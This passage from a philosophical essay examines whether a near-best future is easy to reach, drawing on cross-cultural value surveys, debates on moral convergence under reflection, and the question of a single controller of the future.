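A defender could raise the limit so that it takes more than one star's worth of misery to ruin the future, but then size would matter again. For 1% of bads across all 10²² stars not to ruin the future, the curve would have to level off at about 10²⁰ stars, and a mostly-great future would then need about 200 million galaxies.

### The views that stay easygoing

That leaves joint aggregation with a low limit on humanity's contribution. On this view, a common-sense utopia is already roughly mostly great, and a larger society can have many flaws and still score close to 1. A controller doesn't need ambition or even much moral insight, so Herd's controller, who merely prefers people's happiness to their suffering, would succeed. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing but offer several reasons to reject it.

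One is called scale tipping. A future might contain a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness that exactly balance, plus one common-sense utopia around a single star. The balance is +1, so this future is worth 0.5. Without the extra star, it is worth 0, the same as extinction. It seems very odd that adding one star could change a universe with a million galaxies of misery from worthless to mostly great. On a linear view, the extra star raises the value only from 0 to 10⁻²².

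Very bad futures create problems for moral views whether or not those views limit how bad things can be. Suppose the limit is −1, and a world already contains a thousand units of net misery, worth about −0.999. A coin toss that would either cancel all the misery or add another galaxy of it has an expected value of about −0.5, so it would be an improvement. If there is no limit, the worst futures are far worse than the best are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill use −10,000 as an illustrative value for the worst feasible future, at which a one in 10,000 chance of that future outweighs a guarantee of the best. Anyone who held this view would probably have to favour human extinction, unless they expected aliens to settle the same galaxies and do worse.

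The remaining objection applies to any view that puts the limit on humanity's own contribution, whether it aggregates separately or jointly. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that wanting to make a difference can conflict with benevolence, the desire that the world be better. In an invented case, the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good. Under plan A, humanity adds 1 unit either way, so the total is 1 or 11. Under plan B, it adds 11 units if the rest is empty and nothing otherwise, so the total is 11 or 10. Both plans have the same chance of a total of 11, but otherwise the total is 10 under plan B and only 1 under plan A. Someone who wants the universe to go well should therefore prefer plan B. But on the curve above, plan A ranks higher, because humanity's contribution is worth 0.5 under plan A and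 only 0.46 on average under plan B. Such a view violates stochastic dominance, meaning that it can favour a plan even though another plan is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some.

### The case for an easygoing view

These objections are serious, but linear views have an equally serious problem. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia by a factor of nearly 10¹⁷. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs the certainty of something wonderful. Many people find this hard to accept, even as a claim about what to hope for rather than what to choose.

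In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must either endorse gambles like the last ticket, or reject some trade that slightly lowers the chance of winning, however large the new prize, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

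If the value of a gamble is its expected value, as *No Easy Eutopia* assumes throughout, then unlimited value leads to the reckless gambles and limited value leads to timidity. On the curve g/(g + 1), for example, a hundred common-sense utopias are worth 0.9901, so having them for certain is better than a 99% chance of anything else, however good. Beckstead and Thomas think both options are troubling. They add that if the limit applies to the whole universe, the value of helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could shrink to almost nothing because things went well in remote galaxies long ago. Limiting only humanity's contribution avoids that result but brings in the problem with plans A and B. Fanaticism is therefore a good reason to doubt linear views, but a much weaker one than it would be if the alternatives didn't have comparable problems.

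Ordinary moral judgement also supports easygoing views. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in their forum summary that they strongly share the intuition against giving up common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of a best feasible future, but they conclude that it is mistaken. They may be right, since nobody can picture 10²² stars, and it would be a strange coincidence if value levelled off at roughly the largest society that people find easy to imagine. But they also rely on intuitions about scale tipping, which involve millions of galaxies, so if human judgement is unreliable at that size, both sides' arguments are weaker.

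They also emphasize that easygoing views are a small share of the possible views. But that share depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and it is little evidence of how likely those views are to be true. Easygoing liberalism might be one of many views and still deserve more confidence than all the others combined. The classification also covers only views that assign every future a number. Someone who thinks that nothing is lost when a possible person never exists, or that a free society and a universe of bliss are too different to compare, may see no shortfall in common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill do establish that anyone who wants both an easygoing view and a complete scale of value has to accept some strange implications about very large or very bad futures. Reasonable people will disagree about whether those implications are stranger than the claim that a future with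 a hundred billion wonderful lives at a time achieves only 10⁻²² of the value it could have had.

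## How much do human values differ between people and cultures?

The importance of who takes control depends partly on how much people's values differ. Psychologists and anthropologists have measured these differences for decades, though usually to answer other questions. They find a surprising amount of agreement on broad ideals such as honesty and freedom, but much less on divorce, obedience or whom to sacrifice in an emergency.

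### Shared ideals

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether any society condemns ordinary cooperation. They took 60 societies from around the world, each with at least 1,200 pages of ethnography, and searched the records for seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, fair division of disputed resources, and respect for property. They found 962 observations of whether people thought one of these behaviours good or bad, and in 961 people thought it good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands where, according to one ethnographer, people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other passages about Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

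The coders counted even a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as evidence of approval, and the records covered an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. So the result is good evidence that none of these societies treats cooperation as wrong, but weaker evidence that all of them value all seven kinds.

People can also agree on these rules and still want different futures. Curry and colleagues count favouring one's own family and group as cooperation, but two rulers who both put family first would each give the best star systems to their own relatives. The rules can also conflict. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which two of the seven values clashed, and in half of these the clash was between family and group.

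Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked people to rate more than fifty values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for "opposed to my principles" to 7 for "of supreme importance". They grouped the values into ten types and compared average ratings across representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. They then repeated the comparison with about 14,000 teachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54.

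Benevolence, which covers honesty, helpfulness and loyalty towards people one is close to, came first in all three comparisons. Self-direction and universalism came next. Self-direction includes freedom and creativity, while universalism includes equality and social justice and extends concern to outsiders. Power, which includes wealth, came last every time. Across the 13 nations, each country's average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.92 with those of the others, where 1 is a perfect match.

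The African nations fitted this pattern less well, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African respondents on average ranked conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Some of these samples gave unreliable data, but the same ordering appeared in the others. Several of the 13 "national" samples were also narrow. The sample for China consisted of Shanghai factory workers, and the sample for South Africa consisted of employed white people in one town.

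### Harder choices

The agreement weakens when people have to trade one good thing against another. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander sacrifices one. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put three versions of this problem to 70,000 website visitors. In the first, the bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. In the second, the side track loops back, and the trolley stops only because it hits the worker. In the third, the bystander pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the first version, 72% in the second and 51% in the third.

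The order was the same in every country, but the rates varied a good deal. For example, participants in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice someone than those in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of the visitors were young, college-educated men, which may make the countries look more alike than they are.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) analyses 40 million decisions, collected through a website from people in 233 countries and territories, about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to the summary in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, people all over the world shared nine preferences. The strongest was for sparing humans over animals, followed by more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of countries gave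 these preferences different weights, and people in the Western cluster were much more likely to have a strong preference for saving the greater number. MIT News reports that the researchers found no marked differences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

The pattern is similar in economic games. Awad and colleagues note that most people do not act purely selfishly in them, but cultures differ in what they regard as fair.

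### Are the differences shrinking?

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that modernisation is one of the main forces shaping a population's values. As societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge-based economy, people tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression. If every country followed this path, it might gradually matter less which actor was in control as countries grew wealthier.

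The evidence so far suggests that countries' values are growing further apart. The World Values Survey has collected answers from representative samples since 1981. In the 76 countries with repeated surveys, the gaps between countries' average answers widened on 27 of the 40 value questions asked in every round up to 2022. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* describes the same overall trend. The gaps grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

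Values can also move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. This pattern may be common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports both findings from a 2025 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, which covered 150 norms about what people may do in ordinary situations.

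Becoming more modern may mean different things in different places. *Human Values and Modernization* (2019) applies part of Inglehart and Welzel's method to Schwartz's data, which has two axes, one from conservation to openness to change and the other from self-enhancement to concern for others. The correlation between the axes has one sign in Europe and its former settler colonies and the opposite sign in Asia and Africa. As populations become more open to change, they may therefore become more concerned for others in one region and less concerned in another.

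The divergence isn't uniform, since neighbouring countries have become more alike, and it may not last. Among 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew further apart between the first two decades but did not diverge significantly more in the third. The forty survey questions also cover only part of what people care about. Still, values have not converged worldwide over forty years of trade and mass media.

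### A person, not a country

A single controller's values need not resemble a national average. Averages can match even where individuals disagree completely. If half the people in each of two countries cared only about freedom and the other half only about equality, the countries would have identical averages, but two people picked at random would have an even chance of sharing no values. Schwartz and Bardi's correlation of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence of how much one controller would differ from another.

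Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared the values of individuals as well as countries, using three datasets covering about 169,000 people. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, particularly on the importance of values linked to autonomy, competence and relations with other people. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite that work's finding that a person's country explains, on average, only 2–12% of the variation in individuals' values.

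If ρ is the share of variation in values that lies between countries, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two people from the same country is √(1 − ρ) times that between two people from different countries. This ratio is 0.99 when ρ = 0.02 and 0.94 when ρ = 0.12. For work-related values, where ρ is about 0.15–0.20, it is still around 0.9. So replacing an American controller with another American picked at random would change the controller's broad values nearly as much as replacing them with someone from another country.

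This calculation probably understates the importance of nationality. Some of the variation between individuals is noise from misread questions and careless answers, which makes the country's share of the variation look smaller than it is. Nationality probably also predicts someone's views on divorce or obedience better than it predicts how highly they rate freedom. Even so, people who worry about "American values" or "Chinese values" controlling the future may be giving too much weight to nationality and too little to differences between individuals.

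The same figures are relevant to the proposal to share power among many people who differ as much as strangers picked at random. A group from a single country could have most of that diversity if its members were picked at random. But people who fight for control of AI would not be a random sample. They probably rate power, which came last in Schwartz and Bardi's average ranking, higher than most people do.

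### Would different values lead to very different futures?

Small differences in how much people care about the same things need not lead to large losses of value. Suppose one controller gives pleasure a weight of 0.51 and knowledge a weight of 0.49, and a second person reverses these weights. If value is linear in resources, the controller devotes every galaxy to pleasure. The second person would have preferred knowledge, which they value at 0.51 per galaxy, but they still get 0.49 from pleasure, a loss of only 4%. The loss could be almost total if the two mean different things by "pleasure" and the controller fills the galaxies with happiness machines.

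Ratings of importance can't distinguish these cases, because they show how much people care about a word, not how they would act on it. Turkish respondents, for instance, value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse equality between men and women less strongly. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. Typical examples differed between countries, and people within each country also varied a lot.

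But in a second study, with 677 people, participants could usually tell which value an example from another country was meant to illustrate. This suggests that they shared the abstract idea and differed mainly in the examples it brought to mind. That is encouraging for ordinary values in ordinary settings, but it doesn't show that people would still recognise each other's ideals after a controller had redesigned minds to realise one version of them.

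Much of today's agreement may also be instrumental, meaning that people want the same things because those things help with many different goals. They may still disagree about final goals, the things worth having for their own sake. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that agreement on health, wealth and autonomy is good evidence only of instrumental agreement. Two people with different final goals might both want to start by curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, but their later priorities could have nothing in common. A controller with advanced AI might achieve the shared goals quite early and then have nearly all the galaxies left to use for its other goals.

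That argument is weaker for values such as honesty and loyalty. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence ranks first because groups need their members to cooperate, so parents and teachers instil it early and repeatedly. But a value can be useful to a society and still be final for the person who holds it. Many people brought up to be honest would feel bad about lying even if they were certain to gain by it. So some of the agreement in the surveys is probably about final values, although we can't tell how much from the ratings.

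### What people say under pressure

People also have reasons to express conventional views and, after a while, to believe them. Forethought gives the example of polygamy, which the Mormon church endorsed for much of the nineteenth century. Under heavy pressure from the US government, the church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

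Social pressure may have affected the trolley results too. People tend to trust someone less if they would sacrifice one person to save five. Being distrusted should do the most harm in societies where people have few chances to find new friends and partners, and Awad and colleagues found that people in such societies were less willing to endorse a sacrifice. Across 23 countries, the correlation between willingness and the ease of forming new relationships was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the version of the problem. Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure might change what people believe as well as what they say, although a correlation can't establish that.

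Schwartz and Bardi have some evidence that their respondents were sincere. In Finland and Israel, people who were more inclined to present themselves favourably did not rate the values as more important. Ratings also matched behaviour, including how people voted and which medical specialty they chose. But people may respond to their society's expectations even when they aren't trying to impress a researcher. *What Kinds of Value Motives* separates personal values from prescriptive values, which are what people think their society expects them to value, and examines which of these underlie moral attitudes.

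The difference has limited practical importance for most people, because their neighbours will keep expecting the same things of them. It could matter a great deal for a controller whom nobody can punish or shun. If that person had been kind mainly because others expected it, the survey answers would be a poor guide to how they would act once in control.

### Values for a much larger future

These surveys and experiments leave out most of the questions on which fussy views depend. Respondents rated obedience or chose whom a car should hit, but they were not asked whether a trillion extra happy people would make the universe better, whether a million near-identical lives are worth much more than one, or how human extinction compares with a mediocre future.

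Some of the answers are indirectly relevant to these questions. Nearly everywhere, people prefer to save more lives rather than fewer, but that preference concerns people who already exist, so someone can hold it and see no value in creating new people. A choice between one life and five also doesn't show how people would respond to billions. The preference for humans over animals is stronger still, and if it reflects an inclination to put any unfamiliar mind second, people may give digital minds too little weight.

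Schwartz and Bardi's ranking of values is also only mildly encouraging. Universalism ranks near the top, so a typical person in control of the future would probably care about strangers to some extent. Benevolence towards people close to oneself ranks even higher, but neither value is an obvious reason to settle other galaxies.

Forethought points out that people often have no view on many of the possible moral catastrophes. An actor in control of the future couldn't avoid those questions as an ordinary person can, because leaving the stars empty, or letting owners do as they like with digital minds, would also decide how the future goes.

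## Would careful reflection lead different people to the same values?

A controller with no opinion about digital minds or empty galaxies could try to form a good one before acting. With advanced AI, they could reflect for as long as they liked and get better advice than any ruler has ever had. Many people expect such reflection to lead nearly everyone to the correct view and to acting on it, in which case it would hardly matter who held power. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that he has encountered this expectation even among people who doubt that objective moral truths exist.

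Acting on the correct moral view requires wanting to do whatever turns out to be good, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she cares about them. If she learned that something else would do far more good, she might carry on as before. Someone who helps the poor only because it seems the best thing to do would switch. A controller without this motive could learn the whole truth about ethics and still not change what they do.

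### Extrapolating what people want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the best-known version of the idea. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should extend this reasoning to all of humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. If they were too unpredictable or contradictory, it should leave the question open or shut down safely rather than guess.

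In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues cite this proposal as an example of what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that under ideal conditions rational people would all arrive at a single ethics. But Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a grand unifying moral theory to find. He also allowed that different reasonable ways of setting up the extrapolation might give different answers, and he was content with any of them that led to a nice place to live.

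That may be good enough on an easygoing view, but not on a fussy one. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need more agreement to steer towards a narrow range of futures than to rule a narrow range out. He soon decided that humanity should choose such rules later, rather than have programmers build them in. An AI that followed the rule he first suggested would be good at preventing disasters that nearly everyone would regret, but it would rarely have enough agreement to steer towards a narrow range of futures.

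A single controller could leave out the rest of humanity and have the AI extrapolate only their own wishes. Yudkowsky argues against this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are competent, careful and afraid of spoiling the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same kind of AI. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. At most, they could hope he would follow general advice, such as not to trust his present self, to work out what he would want if he were wiser, and to include everyone else in the calculation. They then see that they should follow this advice themselves. Enemies could therefore agree on a procedure without agreeing on any values, but only if both sides are afraid of being wrong.

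### Great on its own terms

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares argues that if a small group has to take drastic action to stop AI from destroying the world, it should make the world safe and then leave the larger questions to a process that allows for moral growth. He thinks the future should be "great on its own terms" rather than on the terms of whoever was in charge in an emergency, just as the present is better for not having been designed by the Romans. If the group did this properly, he argues, it wouldn't matter who was in it, because reflection would lead to the same outcome from many starting points. He guesses that an AI acting on his own extrapolated wishes would produce nearly the same future as one acting on humanity's, perhaps because his wiser self would ask it to follow humanity's.

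Soares may well be right about himself, since he already cares about fairness and about humanity choosing its own future. But that gives little reason to expect the same of a controller who doesn't.

One commenter on the post replied that reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same values, and that there is no neutral procedure for extrapolating them. The commenter compared moral intuitions to train lines that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. Someone who has travelled only the shared part can continue it in several ways, none of them neutral. This is a problem even with a single controller, because different methods of extrapolating that person's values could give different results.

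A defender of the post answered that people will converge on whether slavery is wrong, even if they never converge on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Individuals can settle matters of taste for themselves. The defender also thought that many deep disagreements depend on false beliefs. On this view, a Catholic who reflected long enough would stop being a Catholic, and might then agree with someone who started as a utilitarian.

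This answer is reasonable for most present-day disputes. It works less well for galaxies nobody lives in yet, because someone has to decide what to fill them with. If value is linear in resources, a choice that looks like a matter of taste, such as a preference between two kinds of bliss, could determine nearly all the value of the future.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, expected that people's values would not differ too widely after reflection. He thought that, if bargaining succeeded, a future shaped by humanity's mixture of long-term interests would be worse by his own standards than one shaped by his values alone, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not by a factor of 1,000. He observed that people tend to make more generous judgements when they think about the far future. He also noted that partiality may do limited damage, since wanting one's own nation to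 flourish isn't so different from wanting people in general to flourish.

Christiano's estimate is optimistic, but a future ten times worse than the best is worth only 0.1, well short of mostly great. His estimate also depends on many people sharing power. He suspects that altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. This requires them to create more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else. A single controller without altruistic aims would then achieve at most about 1% of what an altruist could. Christiano also expects natural selection to favour people who care about the distant future, because they save more and do more to shape later generations. That selection would not occur under a single controller, who has no competitors.

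### Has morality been improving?

People have largely abandoned slavery and improved the position of women, and many who once approved of the old arrangements would now be ashamed of them. If wisdom and education drove these changes, more of both might lead to further progress. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt this.

People judge history by values that the same history produced, so it naturally looks like progress to them. Liberal values could also have spread by luck. If China had industrialised first, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, different values might have spread and seemed just as enlightened. Or liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they might not last once human labour has no economic value.

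Morality has also declined by some standards. Factory farming, for example, did not exist in 1900. On the total view, the shift to smaller families may also be a decline. If the fertility rate in the United States had never fallen below four children per woman, more than a billion people would now live there.

I find luck a less convincing explanation for the end of slavery than for, say, modern attitudes to family size, because enslaved people objected to slavery for good reasons.

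Much past moral progress came from protest, strikes and persuasion by the victims of injustice. But chickens can't organise, people who never come to exist can't complain, and engineers could design digital minds that never object to servitude and even enjoy it. A single controller would weaken this source of progress further, because strikes and protests work only on rulers who need other people's cooperation.

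A controller who previewed the results of reflection would also find it hard to tell whether values had improved or gone astray. Yudkowsky was sure that something about a good future would horrify people today, just as America in 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800, including many abolitionists. A future whose values had gone astray would horrify people too, so the controller couldn't rely on their own reaction.

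### Better facts and better advice

Some moral disagreements are disagreements about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other moral disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI should be very good at correcting both factual errors and mistakes in reasoning, so a controller with good advice would probably avoid many of the errors that past rulers made.

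Leibo and colleagues doubt that careful reflection would lead people to the same values. They point to disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think. They compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can keep or replace and still have a consistent geometry. Their evidence is a good reason not to take convergence for granted, but it comes from people with ordinary brains and a few decades to think, so it can't rule out convergence after a million years of assisted reflection.

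Superintelligence could remove those limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because they can barely do philosophy at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point. But they think longer reflection could also make people's values diverge, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot can end up much farther apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres.

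In a simple model, people's views drift further apart the longer they reflect, unless there is at least a weak pull towards a shared view. Suppose each person's view moves one unit left or right at random with every step of reflection. Two people who start together will typically be about 14 units apart after 100 steps and about 1,400 units apart after a million. If something also draws both of them 1% of the way back towards a common point at every step, they will typically stay about 10 units apart, however long they continue.

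AI advisers might also pull people towards particular values, and not necessarily towards the truth. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that AI models drew on the same broad moral foundations in different languages but emphasised them differently, with fairness, for example, especially prominent in English. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated who was to blame in a dispute. When they agreed on a verdict, the values they cited were also more alike, but the verdicts depended partly on how the researchers structured the debate. Future advisers may be far wiser than these models, but if a controller's advisers all agreed, that might still reflect their shared training or the way the controller had set up the discussion.

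### If there are moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a version on which moral facts exist beyond anything science could discover. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares morality on this view to mathematics, where a human, an alien and an AI would all accept a correct proof. If morality works the same way, humans and AIs could come to share values without anyone forcing them to. The paper gives this at most a decent chance, because it remains unclear what the moral facts are or how anyone would discover them.

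MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but they think it makes people less likely to act on those beliefs. If moral facts don't depend on human wishes, the correct view may strike most people as strange or even alien. How people would respond to it depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Internalists hold that believing something is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn the correct view, as some already prefer not to find out how much they should give to charity. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely believe something is wrong and not care, so a controller might learn the truth and ignore it, much as people now agree that they should give more but don't.

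The weak step is inferring that the correct moral view would be "alien" because it is "independent of human wishes". If people can detect moral facts at all, their firmest convictions, such as that agony is bad, are evidence of those facts, and the correct view should share much with common sense. If they can't, reflection that starts from their convictions is unlikely to find the facts, and convergence fails for a different reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that, even with a large overlap, the unfamiliar part of the correct view could still determine most of the value if that view is fussy.

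To avoid the truth, a controller must also have some suspicion of what it will be. A curious controller might ask an AI about ethics and be persuaded before realising what they would have to give up. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that persuasion would be so easy, because someone who would accept an argument after a million years of thought may not be convinced by it in an afternoon. They compare it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. But an AI would have much longer than an afternoon to explain the argument if the controller were willing to listen.

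A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether, if moral realism is true, people would stop being overconfident in their moral views as they became more intelligent. This could help, since a controller who knew how uncertain to be might avoid devoting every galaxy to one moral theory. But it wouldn't help if the controller had the right degree of confidence in the right theory and didn't care about following it.

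### If there are none

If there are no moral facts, what is good may be closer to what people want, but different people may also have less reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on someone's attitudes. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. Other people would then have the right values only if they came to share your present preferences, and they clearly won't all do that. For example, most people care more about whether they starve than about whether a stranger does.

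A more sophisticated subjectivist says that the good is what you would want after an ideal process of reflection. People with different preferences today might still agree eventually, but only if their ideal processes led to the same conclusions. That could happen if one process were objectively correct. But people usually become subjectivists because they distrust claims of objective correctness in ethics, so it would be odd for them to accept one about how to reflect. If each person instead reflects in whatever way seems best to them, their conclusions will depend on how much weight they give to simplicity or intuition and how far they are willing to move from their initial views.

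Treating an ideal version of oneself as the authority on what to value raises deeper problems than the choice of method. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work on idealised values MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, has explored these problems. A fully informed version of someone would need a mind vastly larger than a human one, and might want things the original person couldn't understand. It is then hard to say whether this being has discovered something precious or merely become someone else. The order of learning may matter as well. If a novel would turn an altruist into an egoist without telling any lies, it's unclear whether ideal reflection should include reading it.

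A person's own wishes can't easily settle how they should reflect. Their present wishes about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken, and relying on their ideal wishes is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. So there may be no definite answer to what a single controller "really" wants, and small accidents early on could affect what happens to billions of galaxies. People's ideal selves may still agree a good deal on what to avoid, since hardly anyone's would want to torture cats or spend the universe's resources on eating bricks.

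People who agreed on a moral theory might still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They still have to decide what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of an enormous range of possible experiences is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions free parameters. They see no reason why shared human preferences would lead both people to the same answers, and compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

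How damaging this is depends on how many free parameters there are and how strongly, if at all, people are pulled towards common answers. Suppose two people must agree on ten independent questions to want the same future. If they have a 50% chance of agreeing on each, they have about a 0.1% chance of agreeing on all ten. This rises to 35% if the chance for each question is 90%, and to 90% if it is 99%. Many disagreements may also lose little value, as when two people give slightly different weights to pleasure and knowledge. The argument is therefore very strong if small differences about the best experience destroy most of the value, but much weaker if several kinds of experience are nearly as good as the best.

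*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) responds to this problem by relying less on what anyone would ideally want. Yudkowsky's proposal would allow an AI to deceive people if their wiser selves would approve. The paper instead proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which help with almost any goal, and leaves room for different values beyond that. Such a standard might make a controller's AI more trustworthy, but it wouldn't favour one use of the galaxies over another.

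### Three ways it could go

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three scenarios, each of which assumes good conditions for reflection:

1. There is almost no convergence between beings who start with different preferences.
2. Humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs do not converge with them.
3. Convergence is broad, and a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs reach the same view and act on it.

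Many people believe something like the second view. It has narrower versions, in which only people of the same nation, religion or moral outlook converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second view is less likely than either of the others. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it, so something about the world itself would have to. The arguments for the correct view might be much better than those for any other, or truly good experiences might incline whoever has them to believe they are good. But such arguments and experiences should also influence aliens and AIs, which would lead to broad convergence.

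This reasoning depends on the assumption that the target is narrow. People have similar brains and many of the same emotions, and these could act like the weak pull in the random-walk model, keeping human views about 10 units apart while aliens settled somewhere else. If any view within 20 units of the target leads to a mostly-great future, humans converge enough that almost any reflective human controller would succeed. If the view has to be within a tenth of a unit, being human hardly helps. *Against Coercion* adds the possibility, between the second and third scenarios, that AIs adopt the moral values that evolved in humans as part of their own worldview, without those values being objectively true.

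### Is this a reason to seek power?

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a calculation to argue that you shouldn't conclude you should try to become the controller yourself, even if almost nobody else would converge on your values. In their example, there is almost no convergence, you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth, by your lights, if you had all the power. A lifetime of successful ambition might multiply your power by 100, which would raise the future's value to one millionth on the same scale, a gain of just under 10⁻⁶.

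If there is broad convergence, with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 0.1 if humanity survives, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also 10⁻⁶. MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than this, so they recommend acting mostly as if convergence were broad, by helping humanity survive and flourish instead of pursuing power. The comparison treats the two scenarios as roughly equally likely. Someone who thought broad convergence was a hundred times less likely than the other scenario would need to be able to do a hundred times as much good in it to make up for that.

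They offer another reason, which they call much more debatable. MacAskill expects that if people's values barely converged, his own values after reflection would probably be closer to common sense and less concerned with filling the cosmos, so less would be at stake for him. This reason doesn't apply to people who want as many galaxies as possible whether or not anyone agrees with them.

The calculation works for ordinary people, but MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who could enormously multiply their own power, which includes the people most likely to become a single controller. Suppose, with invented figures, that the head of an AI company has a 1% chance of gaining complete control. If there is almost no convergence, trying is worth about 0.01 by that person's values, or 10,000 times as much as the ordinary person's gain. If convergence is broad, winning adds almost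 nothing, because someone else would have used the power just as well. The attempt could also do serious harm, since rivals might reason the same way and fight back. If the struggle lowered humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, the loss would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With the two scenarios equally likely, the expected loss would cancel the expected gain.

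## Would a controller keep reflecting, or fix present views in place?

Even if careful reflection would lead a controller to good values, the controller would have to keep reflecting and avoid irreversible choices in the meantime. Nobody could make them do either, so the outcome would depend on what they want once they can have almost anything.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, Ord recommends that humanity make itself safe before deciding what to do with the universe. As *What is existential security* describes his plan, people would first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe and keep it low. They would then enter a long reflection, putting off irreversible choices while they work out what is worth doing, and only afterwards act on the answer. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from the book that describes the reflection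 as a time to consider what humanity truly desires. Suggested lengths range from thousands of years to perhaps a million, a figure *Long reflection* attributes to MacAskill.

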